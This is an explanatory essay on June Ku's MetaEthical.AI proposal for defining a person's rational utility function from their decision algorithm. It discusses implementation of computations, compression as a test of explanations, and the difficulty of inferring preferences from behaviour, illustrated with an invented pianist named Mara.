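# Defining a person's rational utility function from their decision algorithm

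## What is a person's rational utility function?

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what makes it true that someone ought to do or value something. According to one family of answers, you ought to value what you would value if you thought about it well enough. June Ku worked out an unusually explicit version of this idea in a project called MetaEthical.AI. She released it as computer code with a short introduction, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), and restated it more readably later that year in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. On her account, a person ought to have the values captured by their *rational utility function*. Roughly, these are the values that the person's own way of making decisions would lead to if they decided better and nothing irrelevant distorted their values along the way.

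### Utility functions

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces the idea with a mushroom that might be a delicious paddy straw or a poisonous death cap. Suppose you are 80% confident that it's a paddy straw. (Philosophers call a degree of confidence like this a credence.) A good meal is worth +1 to you, going hungry −1, and dying −100. To evaluate eating the mushroom, multiply the utility of each outcome by your credence that eating would lead to it, and add up the results:

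0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2

The expected utility of eating is −19.2. If you don't eat, you go hungry whichever mushroom it is, so the expected utility of abstaining is −1. Abstaining is the better choice, even though the mushroom is probably delicious. Instrumental rationality means doing what best serves your ends given what you believe, and its standard formal account is choosing the option with the highest expected utility.

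A person's utilities can't be measured directly, but they can be inferred from preferences between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did this in 1944, building on an idea Frank Ramsey had used before them. With the utilities above, you would be indifferent between eating the mushroom and going hungry if you were 99/101, or about 98%, confident that it was safe. Someone who knew only that you become indifferent at 98% could infer that hunger lies 98% of the way up a scale with death at the bottom and the good meal at the top. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the relative distances are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) stresses that, as a result, nobody can compare your utilities with someone else's without further assumptions, since the same numbers fit a person for whom the meal is bliss and a person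 who barely notices it.

A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, so it can't be used to compare averages. If two outcomes are numbered 2 and 4, and another two are numbered 0 and 5, an even chance between the first two averages 3, and an even chance between the other two averages 2.5. But if the numbers represent only an order, the 5 can be replaced with a 10, which raises the second average to 5 and reverses the comparison. Ku's prototype had this gap. A reader asked how it would choose between a middling outcome and a coin flip between the best and the worst, and Ku conceded that her utility functions would have to rank lotteries as well as outcomes.

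In decision theory, a person's utilities cover whatever motivates them, including moral principles. "Utility" here does not mean pleasure, money or self-interest.

### Why choices and stated wishes don't settle the matter

Even if preferences fix utilities, inferring a person's utility function from what they choose or say they want has several problems.

A person's choices depend on both her beliefs and her desires. Someone who eats a death cap may want to die, or may feel sure that the mushroom is harmless, so her choice alone doesn't show that she valued death. Some economists identify preferences with choice behaviour, a view called revealed preference theory, but this makes it hard to describe anyone as choosing against what they prefer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a kind of judgement that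 explains choices but is not identical with them.

If we ask people for their judgements instead, those can conflict with the expected utility rule just as their choices do. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in the early 1950s. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a draw from 100 numbered tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between two draws from 100 tickets. In one, 34 tickets pay $2,400, and in the other, 33 tickets pay $2,500. The remaining tickets pay nothing. Many of the same people choose the draw that pays $2,500.

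Suppose these people had a utility function *u*. In the original offer, 66 tickets pay $2,400 whatever you choose, so they cancel out, and preferring the certain money means:

0.34 × *u*($2,400) > 0.33 × *u*($2,500) + 0.01 × *u*($0)

In the changed offer, 66 tickets pay nothing whatever you choose. Once those cancel, preferring the $2,500 implies the same inequality as before, but reversed. No assignment of utilities satisfies both. People show this pattern in what they say as well as in what they choose, so interviewing them doesn't resolve the contradiction. Many also see nothing irrational in it, and if they are right, the fault lies with expected utility theory. Either way, these people have no existing utility function for an observer to discover.

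Where a preference came from may also matter. An encyclopedia entry on *Preferences* records the objection that preferences produced by brainwashing or false information should not count in determining what is rational or right. Conflict between preferences may even result from how the brain works. *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, an older forum post, presents three valuation systems in the brain as part of the leading theory of human choice. It supposes that all three influence choice but disagree with one another, and that on reflection we would reject the verdicts of two of them. If something like this is true, a person's choices reflect both preferences she endorses and preferences she would disown.

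Mara, an invented person, practises the piano when she is rested and scrolls on her phone when she is tired. She wishes she cared more about practising.

Mara may value practising all along and choose badly because she's tired, or she may value an easy evening more when she's tired and choose well. Her evenings would look the same either way. Her wish doesn't settle which is true, because it is a wish about her own wants rather than a wish to practise, and she can have it while currently caring more about her phone. She might also have picked it up from a parent who prized music and never have examined it.

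### Ku's definition

Ku proposes deriving Mara's rational utility function from her own decision algorithm. A decision algorithm is a formal description of a person in terms of credences, preferences and decisions, with rules for how these change. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* defines a brain's rational utility function as the one its decision algorithm would reach "if it were to make more optimal decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value".

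The "optimal decisions" in this definition are decisions about what to value or how to decide, not everyday decisions such as practising instead of scrolling. They are optimal when they best satisfy the person's own *higher-order* utility function, which ranks ways of valuing and deciding, whereas an ordinary utility function ranks outcomes. A distortion is a change in values with any other cause, and Ku expects these causes to include noise, biases and mere associations. If Mara came to care more about the piano because that met her own standards for what to care about, the change would count towards her rational utility function. It presumably wouldn't count if she came to care more because a pianist she had a crush on moved in next door.

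Ku's full specification allows for more than one place where Mara's algorithm might end up. It considers all the ways a person might develop from their present state and combines the resulting utility functions, giving some more weight than others.

Ku first attributes a decision algorithm to a brain, and then idealises it by working out what its values would become under the conditions in the definition. Attribution comes first because nobody can work out what Mara's standards would recommend without knowing what they are, and they can't be read directly from her neurons. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of intentionality. If people are large swarms of particles, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts it, what about such a swarm determines what it believes or wants? Ku gives the functionalist answer that a physical state counts as a belief or a desire when it plays the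 right role. In the attribution stage, she tries to specify that role precisely enough for a computer.

(The abstract of *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* also mentions two stages, but there Ku is dividing up the attribution alone. She identifies the syntax of the brain's mental content by selecting a decision algorithm, and then gives that content a meaning, starting from sense data that refer to their own occurrence and building up by logical and causal combination.)

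Any number of algorithms might serve as descriptions of one brain. Ku picks the one that best satisfies six requirements:

1. Form: it has the mathematical structure of a decision algorithm.
2. Implementation: a function maps brain states to states of the algorithm, so that following the brain forward and then translating gives the same decision as translating first and then following the algorithm.
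3. Compression: describing the brain as running this algorithm greatly shortens the account of how one brain state causes the next.
4. Probabilistic coherence: the credences obey the laws of probability and fit the causal models that the person holds.
5. Instrumental rationality: the decisions serve the person's utility function, both the first-order one that ranks outcomes and the higher-order one.
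6. Ambition: the algorithm explains as much of the brain's behaviour as possible.

A candidate has to meet the conditions of form and implementation. The other criteria come in degrees, so a candidate can presumably do slightly worse on one and make up for it on another. If perfect rationality were required instead, anyone who chose as Allais's subjects did would have no decision algorithm. Coherence and rationality together make up what philosophers call charity, the rule of preferring interpretations on which a person makes more sense.

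The winning algorithm has to account for Mara's practising, her scrolling and her wishing. Because the algorithm includes a higher-order utility function, her wish can be evidence about her standards without determining them.

### What Ku assumes, and what she wanted it for

Ku makes two very large assumptions. She supposes that the computer has no limits on speed or memory, and that it has a causal model covering the whole world in fine physical detail, including the brains of adult humans. She tends to picture an oracle that has the model, though she thinks detailed whole-brain emulations would probably do. Her procedure uses the model to determine how a brain would respond to all possible inputs, not just the ones it actually receives.

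These assumptions are meant to separate the philosophical problem from the practical one. Suppose you knew the state of every neuron in Mara's head at every moment and could compute anything from it. You still wouldn't know whether she values practising when she's tired unless you also knew which facts about neurons determine that. Ku wants to identify those facts, and she hopes that only engineering problems will remain once she has.

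One reader of the 2019 introduction doubted that the work was only engineering. The comments in Ku's code include the instruction to map each brain to "its rational self's values", and he wondered how many scientific breakthroughs we would need to learn how to do that. Ku asked him to name a specific function that nobody knows how to compute. The only uncomputable step she knew of was measuring how short a description can get, and she thought a finite approximation could replace it. The rest would run in principle, though extremely slowly. She also estimated that around 42% of the procedures had an automated test, generally the easier ones, and expected any bugs in the rest to be fairly minor. That expectation is hard to check because, as she pointed out, code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on real ones.

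Ku wanted to define a goal for an AI. She shared the worry that machines may come to exceed human intelligence without becoming ethical, and that a hand-written list of values would leave out something important. So she wanted to specify how to find out what people ought to value and let the machine work out the content. The AI's goal would come from translating each person's rational utility function into terms of things in the world, and then combining the results across people. She summarized the proposal as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, and no real computer could run either AIXI or Ku's proposal.

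A reader can reject all these claims about AI and still assess the metaethics. Ku makes this point in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. She adds that her inquiry began before the arguments about AI that later made it urgent, and that her code is in a sense just another notation for what philosophers might write in mathematical logic. If her definition is correct, it specifies what makes it true that Mara ought to care more about the piano, whether or not anyone ever builds the machine.

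Some objections therefore count against one use of the definition and not the other. A program that would take longer than the age of the universe to finish is useless, but a definition can be correct even if nobody can ever compute what it picks out. Similarly, an engineer has to obtain the complete causal model, while a philosopher needs only the claim that the facts about what Mara ought to value depend on facts about her brain and the world. If the definition is wrong about what Mara ought to value, however, it fails for both uses.

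Philosophers had long proposed that what is good for someone is what they would want if they were suitably informed and rational. A human reader can fill in "suitably" with common sense, but a computer can't, so Ku's engineering purpose requires her to specify what the word means. She defines it by the person's own higher-order standards. She stays officially neutral about what those standards are in humans, though she suspects that they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and particular judgements fit together after revision.

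This is a substantial commitment, and even people with no interest in AI have good reason to dispute it. Ku mostly doesn't believe in norms that bind all agents whatever they are like. She expects a good deal of overlap among humans because of their shared evolutionary history, with subtler differences from upbringing and environment, but her definition doesn't guarantee that overlap. If Mara's standards favour the piano and her neighbour's favour the phone, then on Ku's view they ought to value different things, and neither is mistaken.

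## When does a brain count as running a particular decision algorithm?

Ku's procedure starts from a *causal model* of a brain, a concept she takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal model lists variables and gives each one a mechanism, a rule for computing its value from the values of other variables. A small model of Mara could have three variables: whether she slept well, whether she is tired, and whether she scrolls on her phone. If she is tired exactly when she slept badly, and scrolls exactly when she is tired, the model can predict whether she scrolls from whether she slept well.

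It also predicts what would happen if someone interfered. To model giving Mara enough coffee to wake her up, you replace the mechanism for tiredness with the fixed value "not tired" and recompute whatever depends on it. She doesn't scroll, however badly she slept. To model hiding her phone, you set scrolling to "no" and leave the other mechanisms unchanged. She is still tired, because her tiredness doesn't depend on whether she scrolls. You couldn't learn this from a record of her ordinary evenings, since tiredness and scrolling always occur together on those evenings.

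*New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* represents the world and each brain as *causal Markov models*, which Ku describes as a convenient way of generating causal models. In mathematics, "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the present state and not on how the system got there. So a causal Markov model presumably gives a rule for getting from one moment to the next, and applying the rule repeatedly generates a causal model with a separate copy of every variable for each moment. This is useful for brains, which are full of loops. If two neurons excite each other, it's unclear which one to compute first. Having separate variables for each moment removes the loop, because each neuron then affects the other only a moment later.

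Ku's code then pairs the brain with a decision algorithm, which she defines as a tuple, meaning an ordered list of components. Judging by the work she has it do, the list needs at least these:

- inputs, in the form of sense data
- credences about what is the case and what causes what, stated in the brain's own inner expressions
- a first-order and a higher-order utility function
- outputs, which include both actions and decisions about what to value or how to decide
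- a rule for how the present state and the inputs produce the next state and the outputs.

This is a reconstruction, and Ku's own list may divide the same material differently.

### Two routes to the same decision

Ku's implementation condition says that the two routes from a brain state to a decision, translating after running or before, must always agree. She puts this in words. To write it as an equation, let *B* take each brain state to the next one, let *D* do the same for states of the algorithm, and let *f* be the implementation function. Then for every brain state *b*:

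*f*(*B*(*b*)) = *D*(*f*(*b*))

Suppose a toy brain has two neurons, each either on (1) or off (0), so it has four possible states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. At every step, the left neuron flips, and the right neuron copies the left neuron's value from before the flip. The algorithm has two states, Practise and Scroll, and alternates between them. Let *f* translate "left neuron on" as Practise and "left neuron off" as Scroll.

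| Brain state | Next brain state | Run the brain, then translate | Translate the brain state | Translate, then run the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | Practise | Scroll | Practise |
| 01 | 10 | Practise | Scroll | Practise |
| 10 | 01 | Scroll | Practise | Scroll |
| 11 | 01 | Scroll | Practise | Scroll |

The third and fifth columns agree in every row, so this brain implements this algorithm under *f*. The translation leaves out the right neuron, which is fine because an algorithm is supposed to omit details that don't affect the decision.

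Another translation uses only the right neuron, with "off" as Practise and "on" as Scroll. It matches the algorithm when the brain starts in 10, because the brain then alternates between 10 and 01, which translate as Practise and Scroll. But it fails when the brain starts in 00. That state translates as Practise, and so does the next state, 10, whereas the algorithm moves from Practise to Scroll. Watching the brain alternate would never reveal this failure, because no state of this brain leads to 00.

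Real brains also receive inputs, so the condition has to cover them. If *x* is an input to the brain and *x′* is its counterpart in the algorithm, the equation becomes *f*(*B*(*b*, *x*)) = *D*(*f*(*b*), *x′*). Since Ku considers a brain's responses to all possible inputs, the equation has to hold for every *x*.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a more demanding version of the condition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. If you change something in the brain, let it run and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, you must get the same result as if you had made the corresponding change to the algorithm and run that. They have tried this on artificial neural networks, where researchers can measure and alter anything they like, which they can't do with brains.

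One of their networks had learned to report whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. The obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, does the same for the second, and compares the answers. No set of neurons corresponded to either intermediate check. But the researchers found the algorithm's steps when they treated weighted mixtures of many neurons' activity as the variables, instead of the neurons themselves. If brains are similar, an implementation function for Mara won't assign the label "wants to practise" to a cluster of cells.

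### Why a rock doesn't run Mara's algorithm

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical system runs every finite automaton, an abstract machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. John Searle made a similar claim soon afterwards. According to Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Searle held that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

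Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains how Putnam's proof works. Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. We can call the range of states it passes through in the first minute *s*₁, in the second minute *s*₂, and so on up to *s*₇. If we want the rock to run an algorithm that alternates between Practise and Scroll, we define Practise as "being in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇" and Scroll as "being in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆". The rock then alternates between Practise and Scroll, switching each minute. The same method works for any other sequence.

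If this counted as implementation, Ku's condition would be useless, because the rock would have Mara's values and Mara's brain would run her neighbour's decision algorithm as well as her own.

Chalmers objects that the rock would not have gone through the same sequence of states if things had gone differently. Had someone kicked it at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state that the translation doesn't cover. An implementation has to move from Practise to Scroll reliably, however it came to be in Practise. It also has to get the transitions right for states that never come up, and the right-neuron translation of the toy brain failed this test. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) illustrates the point with multiplication. Matching a system's states to 3 × 3 = 9 on one occasion doesn't show that it multiplies, since other inputs would also have to produce the right answers.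 Chalmers doesn't rely on the argument that "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" is a list someone made up afterwards rather than a real physical state, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule it out.

Chalmers then shows that Putnam's argument about the rock can survive this objection with a small repair. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position you put it in. A scratch on the surface might serve as the dial. [3, 1] means that the clock is at 3 and the dial is at 1.

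We can add a third state, Ill, to the alternating algorithm, with the rule that Ill leads to Practise. On the actual run the dial is at 1, and we translate [1, 1] as Practise, [2, 1] as Scroll, [3, 1] as Practise, and so on. Ill never occurs on this run, so we use the other dial position and translate [1, 2] as Ill, [2, 2] as Practise, [3, 2] as Scroll, and so on. If the rock had been in Ill, it would have gone on to Practise, because the clock would have moved from 1 to 2 while the dial stayed at 2. Every rule of the algorithm therefore holds, including those for states that never occur. Chalmers concludes that anything with a clock and a dial implements every finite automaton that takes no input.

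Correct counterfactuals are therefore not enough. In the automata above, a state is a single label with no internal structure. To fix the problem, Chalmers replaces these automata with *combinatorial state automata*, whose states have several components. As Geiger and colleagues summarise the requirement, the physical system must divide into suitable parts whose causal relations to one another mirror the relations among the automaton's components.

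This is a much stronger demand. Mara's state includes a credence that the neighbours are asleep and a desire to practise. Raising only the credence would make her close the window before she plays, and lowering only the desire would stop her from playing. A system that implements her algorithm must have something that corresponds to the credence and something else that corresponds to the desire, and changing either must have the right effects. The rock has only its clock and its dial, and moving the dial changes the translation of everything at once rather than just the credence or just the desire.

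Ku says she combines Chalmers's account of implementation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of explaining something's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Her requirement that the two routes agree refers to states, not parts, so something else in her definition has to protect against clocks and dials. The decision algorithm's components could do this if the implementation function has to respect them. The compression requirement would also help, since a translation that lists the rock's states one by one is no shorter than the history it describes.

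### What Chalmers's reply leaves open

Even with structured states and the right counterfactuals, one object can run more than one computation. Take an electronic gate that puts out 5 volts when both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes AND. If 0 volts means "true", the output is true whenever at least one input is true, so the same gate computes OR. Both readings hold for all possible inputs and treat the gate's two input wires as separate parts. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses this example to argue that a computation always depends on an observer's choice of mapping.

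Shagrir thinks that cases in which one system runs several automata at once undermine the claim that running the right automaton is enough for having a mind. These cases are less of a problem for Ku, who never claims that implementation alone settles what someone believes or wants. In her account, implementation only limits the candidates, and the remaining criteria are needed to select among them. But *From Maps to Metabolism* goes too far if it concludes that a system can be interpreted as computing anything. The gate has two interpretations, and it doesn't compute "exactly one input is true" under either of them.

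The freedom to choose a mapping matters most for the steps between input and output, which is where beliefs and desires would be. Geiger and colleagues compare two circuits for the task with two pairs of objects. One checks each pair separately and then compares the answers. The other has one component that checks the first pair and another that works out the final answer directly from all four objects, so no component checks the second pair. But you can define a new variable that is "on" when the two components agree, and it is on exactly when the second pair match. Under that translation, the second circuit implements the first, including the step it seemed to lack. Whether it really checks the second pair therefore depends on which translations you allow. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, and suggest that the choice of class should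 depend on what we want from computational explanations. This isn't enough for Ku, because she wants facts about what Mara ought to value, and those shouldn't vary with an investigator's purposes.

Some philosophers deny that counterfactuals should matter. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends only a weaker version of Putnam's conclusion: over a finite period, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton running a given program. If what a mind is like depends only on what actually happens in it, this weaker result may be all the critic needs. It is much less of a problem for Ku, because a person's rational utility function is the one their algorithm *would* reach under better conditions, and a translation that fits only the actual course of events gives her nothing to extrapolate from.

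A more awkward problem for Ku is that people make mistakes. Suppose a network performs the task with the two pairs correctly except for one combination of objects, which it always gets wrong. As Geiger and colleagues point out, the network strictly speaking implements a slightly different algorithm from the correct one, with the error built in. We can say that it misrepresents those objects as matching only if we prefer the simpler algorithm to the more accurate one. Ku's two routes must *always* agree, so if Mara's brain has a quirk that makes her reach for her phone whenever she hears a particular ringtone, an exact translation has to put the quirk somewhere in the algorithm, possibly among her desires. Ku could avoid this by letting the algorithm cover only part of the brain's behaviour. Her ambition criterion seems to allow this, since it requires the algorithm to cover as much as possible,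 not everything.

### How the algorithm's symbols get their meaning

We could learn from an implementation function that Mara assigns high utility to some inner expression without learning that the expression is about a piano. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, sense data refer to their own occurrence, and all other meanings are logical and causal combinations of sense data. A patch of black in Mara's visual field means something like "this is happening", and her expression for her piano might mean "whatever causes this look, this sound and this resistance under my fingers".

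According to Ku, we should attribute the more elaborate content "the cause of this and that sensory state" to a brain only if doing so explains the brain's workings better than attributing "this sensory state" does. Her example of such evidence is reasoning that follows the axioms of Pearl's causal models. Suppose Mara closes her eyes and still expects a note when she presses a key. She also knows that covering her ears would stop the sound from reaching her without stopping the strings from vibrating. This is much easier to explain if some of her thoughts are about an object that causes her sensations than if all of them are about the sensations themselves.

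Philosophers call a view like this *descriptivist* because it holds that an expression refers to whatever fits an associated description. Its main rival is the causal theory of reference, on which an expression refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to its use, whether or not the speaker could describe it. Ku calls herself a neo-descriptivist. She points out that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to the same animals and still differ in meaning. They differ in *intension*, which is roughly a function that takes each possible world and returns what the expression refers to there. In a world where some animals had hearts and no kidneys, the two expressions would refer to different sets of animals. Ku wants to explain what a brain does by what goes on inside it, and intensions suit this purpose because they don't depend on which world the brain is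 actually in.

The descriptions have to be specific enough. A note has many causes, including the string, the hammer and Mara's own finger, so "the cause of this sound" doesn't pick out the piano. Combining several sensations narrows down the possible causes, since her finger doesn't cause the sight of the keyboard. Philosophers have long disputed, in debates about descriptivism, whether people's inner descriptions are generally rich enough to pick out what they have in mind, and Ku takes one side.

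In a 2021 discussion of her project, a commenter argued that the inside of a system can't determine what its goals are about. Suppose a thermostat has a metal strip that bends with the temperature and closes a switch when the room gets cold. The thermostat keeps the room warm if the switch turns on a heater, but makes a cold room colder if it turns on an air conditioner. The strip and the switch are identical in both cases, so you can't tell what the thermostat is for without checking what the switch is connected to.

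The commenter thought people are similar. If a newcomer to Earth first met someone with an electrode stimulating their brain's pleasure centres, it might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it first met our distant ancestors instead, it might conclude that humans value nutritious food or healthy babies, even though the brains are nearly the same and only their surroundings differ.

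Ku replied that the simplest systems with beliefs and desires probably refer only to their own sensory states. On this view, the thermostat has no goal about the room in either house, so its goals are the same in both. The wire changes only what the thermostat does to the room.

It's doubtful that the thermostat has a goal about its own strip. To close the switch in order to change how the strip is bent, it would need some expectation about what closing the switch does, and nothing in it plays that role. Mara, however, presses a key because she expects a note. If someone disconnected the strings overnight, she would press the key, hear nothing and start looking for the fault. That response distinguishes wanting to hear a note from wanting to press a key, and Ku's procedure takes it into account because it considers how her brain would react to possible inputs. So Ku's reply works better for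 Mara than for simpler creatures. A newborn who cries when hungry, without any idea of what would help, may be closer to the thermostat. Ku's proposal covers only adult human brains, so she doesn't have to say what the newborn wants.

The commenter accepted much of this but asked for whom an explanation has to be better, since Ku attributes whatever content gives the *better explanation* of the brain. A being that could track every particle in Mara's head would predict which key she was about to press without attributing any beliefs or desires to her. As a functionalist, Ku holds that beliefs and desires are real, not just a convenience for observers with limited knowledge. To defend this, she needs a standard for better explanations that applies even to a being that doesn't need to attribute beliefs and desires. The standard she relies on most is the length of the description.

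## Can the shortest description of a person reveal what they value?

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a chosen language, that outputs a description of it. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because they have no pattern that would let a program be much shorter than the full list.

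An object's complexity depends on the language used to describe it. Pianos are simpler in a language with a built-in command for drawing them. But if a 5,000-bit program in one language can run everything written in another, then no object's complexity in the first language exceeds its complexity in the second by more than 5,000 bits. Nothing limits how long such a program has to be, though, so an object's complexity can still differ enormously between two languages.

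No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. If one could, you could write a program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is over a million bits. That program might be a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. You can show that an object's complexity is *at most* some number by finding a program of that length, but you generally can't show that no shorter program exists. The finite approximation Ku has in mind could therefore rank two decision algorithms in the wrong order without anyone being able to tell.

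### What compression is supposed to pick out

Ku wants to compress a brain's *causal transition function*, the rule that takes each state of the brain to the next. A brain with only 20 neurons, each on or off, has 1,048,576 possible states, so a table giving the next state for each would take about 21 million bits. But if the first neuron does the opposite of the last and every other neuron copies its left-hand neighbour, a program of a few hundred bits can replace the table.

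Ku states her criterion in words. One way to reconstruct it as a formula is:

bits saved = length of the table − (length of the decision algorithm + length of the translation + length of the corrections)

The translation is the implementation function. Its length has to count towards the total, or compression wouldn't help exclude the rock. The corrections cover everything the neurons do that the decision algorithm leaves out.

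Dennett (1991) makes the philosophical case for compression in *Real Patterns*. He asked whether beliefs are real and compared them to centres of gravity, which are only mathematical points but are useful in physics. The centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he has ever lost is just as well defined, but nobody needs it to describe anything. He thinks the idea of a pattern can explain why some abstract things deserve to be taken seriously.

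Dennett's example is a set of pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. A program printed the same row of black bars in every picture, but with varying numbers of random errors. Transmitting any picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, it takes fewer bits to describe the bars and then list the wrong dots. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so nine wrong dots add only about 90 bits to the description of the bars. If half the dots are wrong, listing them makes the description no shorter than the dot-by-dot one. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

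This lets Ku answer the commenter who asked for whom an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is better. The short description of Mara as someone who wants to hear a note exists even if a perfect predictor can do without it, just as the bars in a picture exist even if you read the picture out dot by dot without noticing them.

The answer is less convincing when the short description is inexact. Dennett points out that we often want only to say that a picture shows bars with 25% noise, and don't care which dots are wrong. A description of Mara's beliefs and desires is inexact in the same way, because it omits nearly everything her neurons do. An exact description would have to include the neurons, and with the laws of physics added, it might not need to mention desires. So somebody has to decide which details to drop, and Dennett thinks that depends on our interests. Ku could reply that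 an algorithm may leave out whatever makes no difference to a person's decisions, whatever our interests are. But to apply this rule, you already need to know which events in the brain are decisions. The commenter concluded that if we ever built a perfect predictor, we should tell it to model us by *our* standards for what counts as a belief or a desire.

Dennett's definition also allows more patterns than Ku can use, because any description shorter than the dot-by-dot list captures a real pattern, and the same data can contain several. Later work by Martínez and a co-author makes the definition more precise using *conditional* Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs one thing when given another as input. But Ku has to choose a single decision algorithm for Mara, so she needs compression to rank the candidates, not just to show that they are real patterns.

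### From a physical object to its goals

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, proposes a way of ranking candidate goals for any physical object. His worlds are cellular automata, collections of cells that change according to fixed rules, and nothing in them comes labelled as an agent. To find out what a clump of cells wants, he treats each utility function *u* as a hypothesis about where the clump came from, namely that someone chose it in order to maximise *u*. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of the hypothesis:

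P(*u* | object) = P(object | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(object)

P(*u*) is how plausible the goal is before you look at the object. Oesterheld suggests making it lower for goals that take longer to write down. P(object | *u*) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser trying to maximise *u* would pick this object.

Suppose the goal "there is piano music" takes 20 bits to write down, the goal "there is more disorder" takes 10, and each extra bit halves the prior probability. Disorder then starts out 1,024 times as probable as piano music. But nearly every object increases disorder, so a chooser with that goal has little reason to pick Mara's brain in particular. Say it would pick her brain with probability 2⁻³⁰, while a chooser who wants piano music would pick it with probability 2⁻¹⁰. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives 2⁻²⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰ = 2⁻³⁰ for piano music and 2⁻¹⁰ × 2⁻³⁰ =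 2⁻⁴⁰ for disorder, so piano music is now 1,024 times as probable as disorder.

Oesterheld acknowledges that this method relies heavily on judgement, since he calls the priors "ultimately subjective" and notes that philosophers disagree about what a rational chooser would do. He says that a purely physical world contains only the object and no true intentions, so he doesn't think the probabilities concern a hidden fact. He therefore defines the object's welfare as an average over all possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities. Ku, by contrast, is a realist about beliefs and desires, so she needs a method like this to find the ones a person already has.

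The calculation also assumes that the chooser is approximately rational. Without an assumption like this, the fact that an object promotes piano music is no evidence that anyone wanted piano music.

### Five readings of Mara

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask how much we can learn about a person's wants by preferring simple explanations of their behaviour, if we don't know how rational the person is. They describe the person's behaviour as a *policy*, which specifies what the person does in every possible situation. A *reward function* represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A *planner* is a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. It represents how the person turns wants into actions, including their biases and lapses.

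A planner-reward pair is *compatible* with a policy if applying its planner to its reward function yields exactly that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy and how the environment works, so the observer can predict everything the person does and has nothing more to learn from watching.

Mara's policy is to practise when she is rested and scroll when she is tired. A natural reading is that she always values practising but gives in when she's tired. Armstrong and Mindermann's method produces four more readings. They call three degenerate because you can construct them mechanically from any policy. The fourth reverses the signs in the natural reading.

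| Reading | Rewards | How Mara chooses | Rested | Tired | What would be best for her when tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Practising 1, scrolling 0, whether rested or tired | When rested, takes the highest reward; when tired, picks up her phone whatever the rewards | Practises | Scrolls | Practising |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Practises when rested and scrolls when tired, whatever the rewards | Practises | Scrolls | Nothing in particular |
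| Greedy | 1 for practising when rested and for scrolling when tired, 0 otherwise | Takes the highest reward | Practises | Scrolls | Scrolling |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for practising when rested and for scrolling when tired, 0 otherwise | Takes the lowest reward | Practises | Scrolls | Practising |
| Sign-flipped | Practising −1, scrolling 0, whether rested or tired | When rested, takes the lowest reward; when tired, picks up her phone whatever the rewards | Practises | Scrolls | Scrolling |

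All five readings predict the same behaviour, but they differ on what Mara wants. On the sign-flipped reading, she hates practising and makes herself do it whenever she's fresh enough to choose. The greedy reading could be right about Mara, who may prefer an easy evening when she's tired, but it becomes absurd when applied to everyone. If people always take the highest reward, then someone who locks himself out of his flat wanted to be locked out. A comment under *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* imagines aliens who make this mistake. They see people passing up profitable trades everywhere and conclude that humans don't want to be rich.

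Observing more of Mara's behavior doesn't settle what she values. If she tells her friends that she loves the piano, or pays for lessons, those actions are already part of her complete policy, and each method of construction still works when the policy includes them. On the sign-flipped reading, she systematically says the opposite of what would serve her. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, one of a series of forum posts on the problem, Armstrong calls such agents perfectly plausible, though they don't fit our models of what humans are like.

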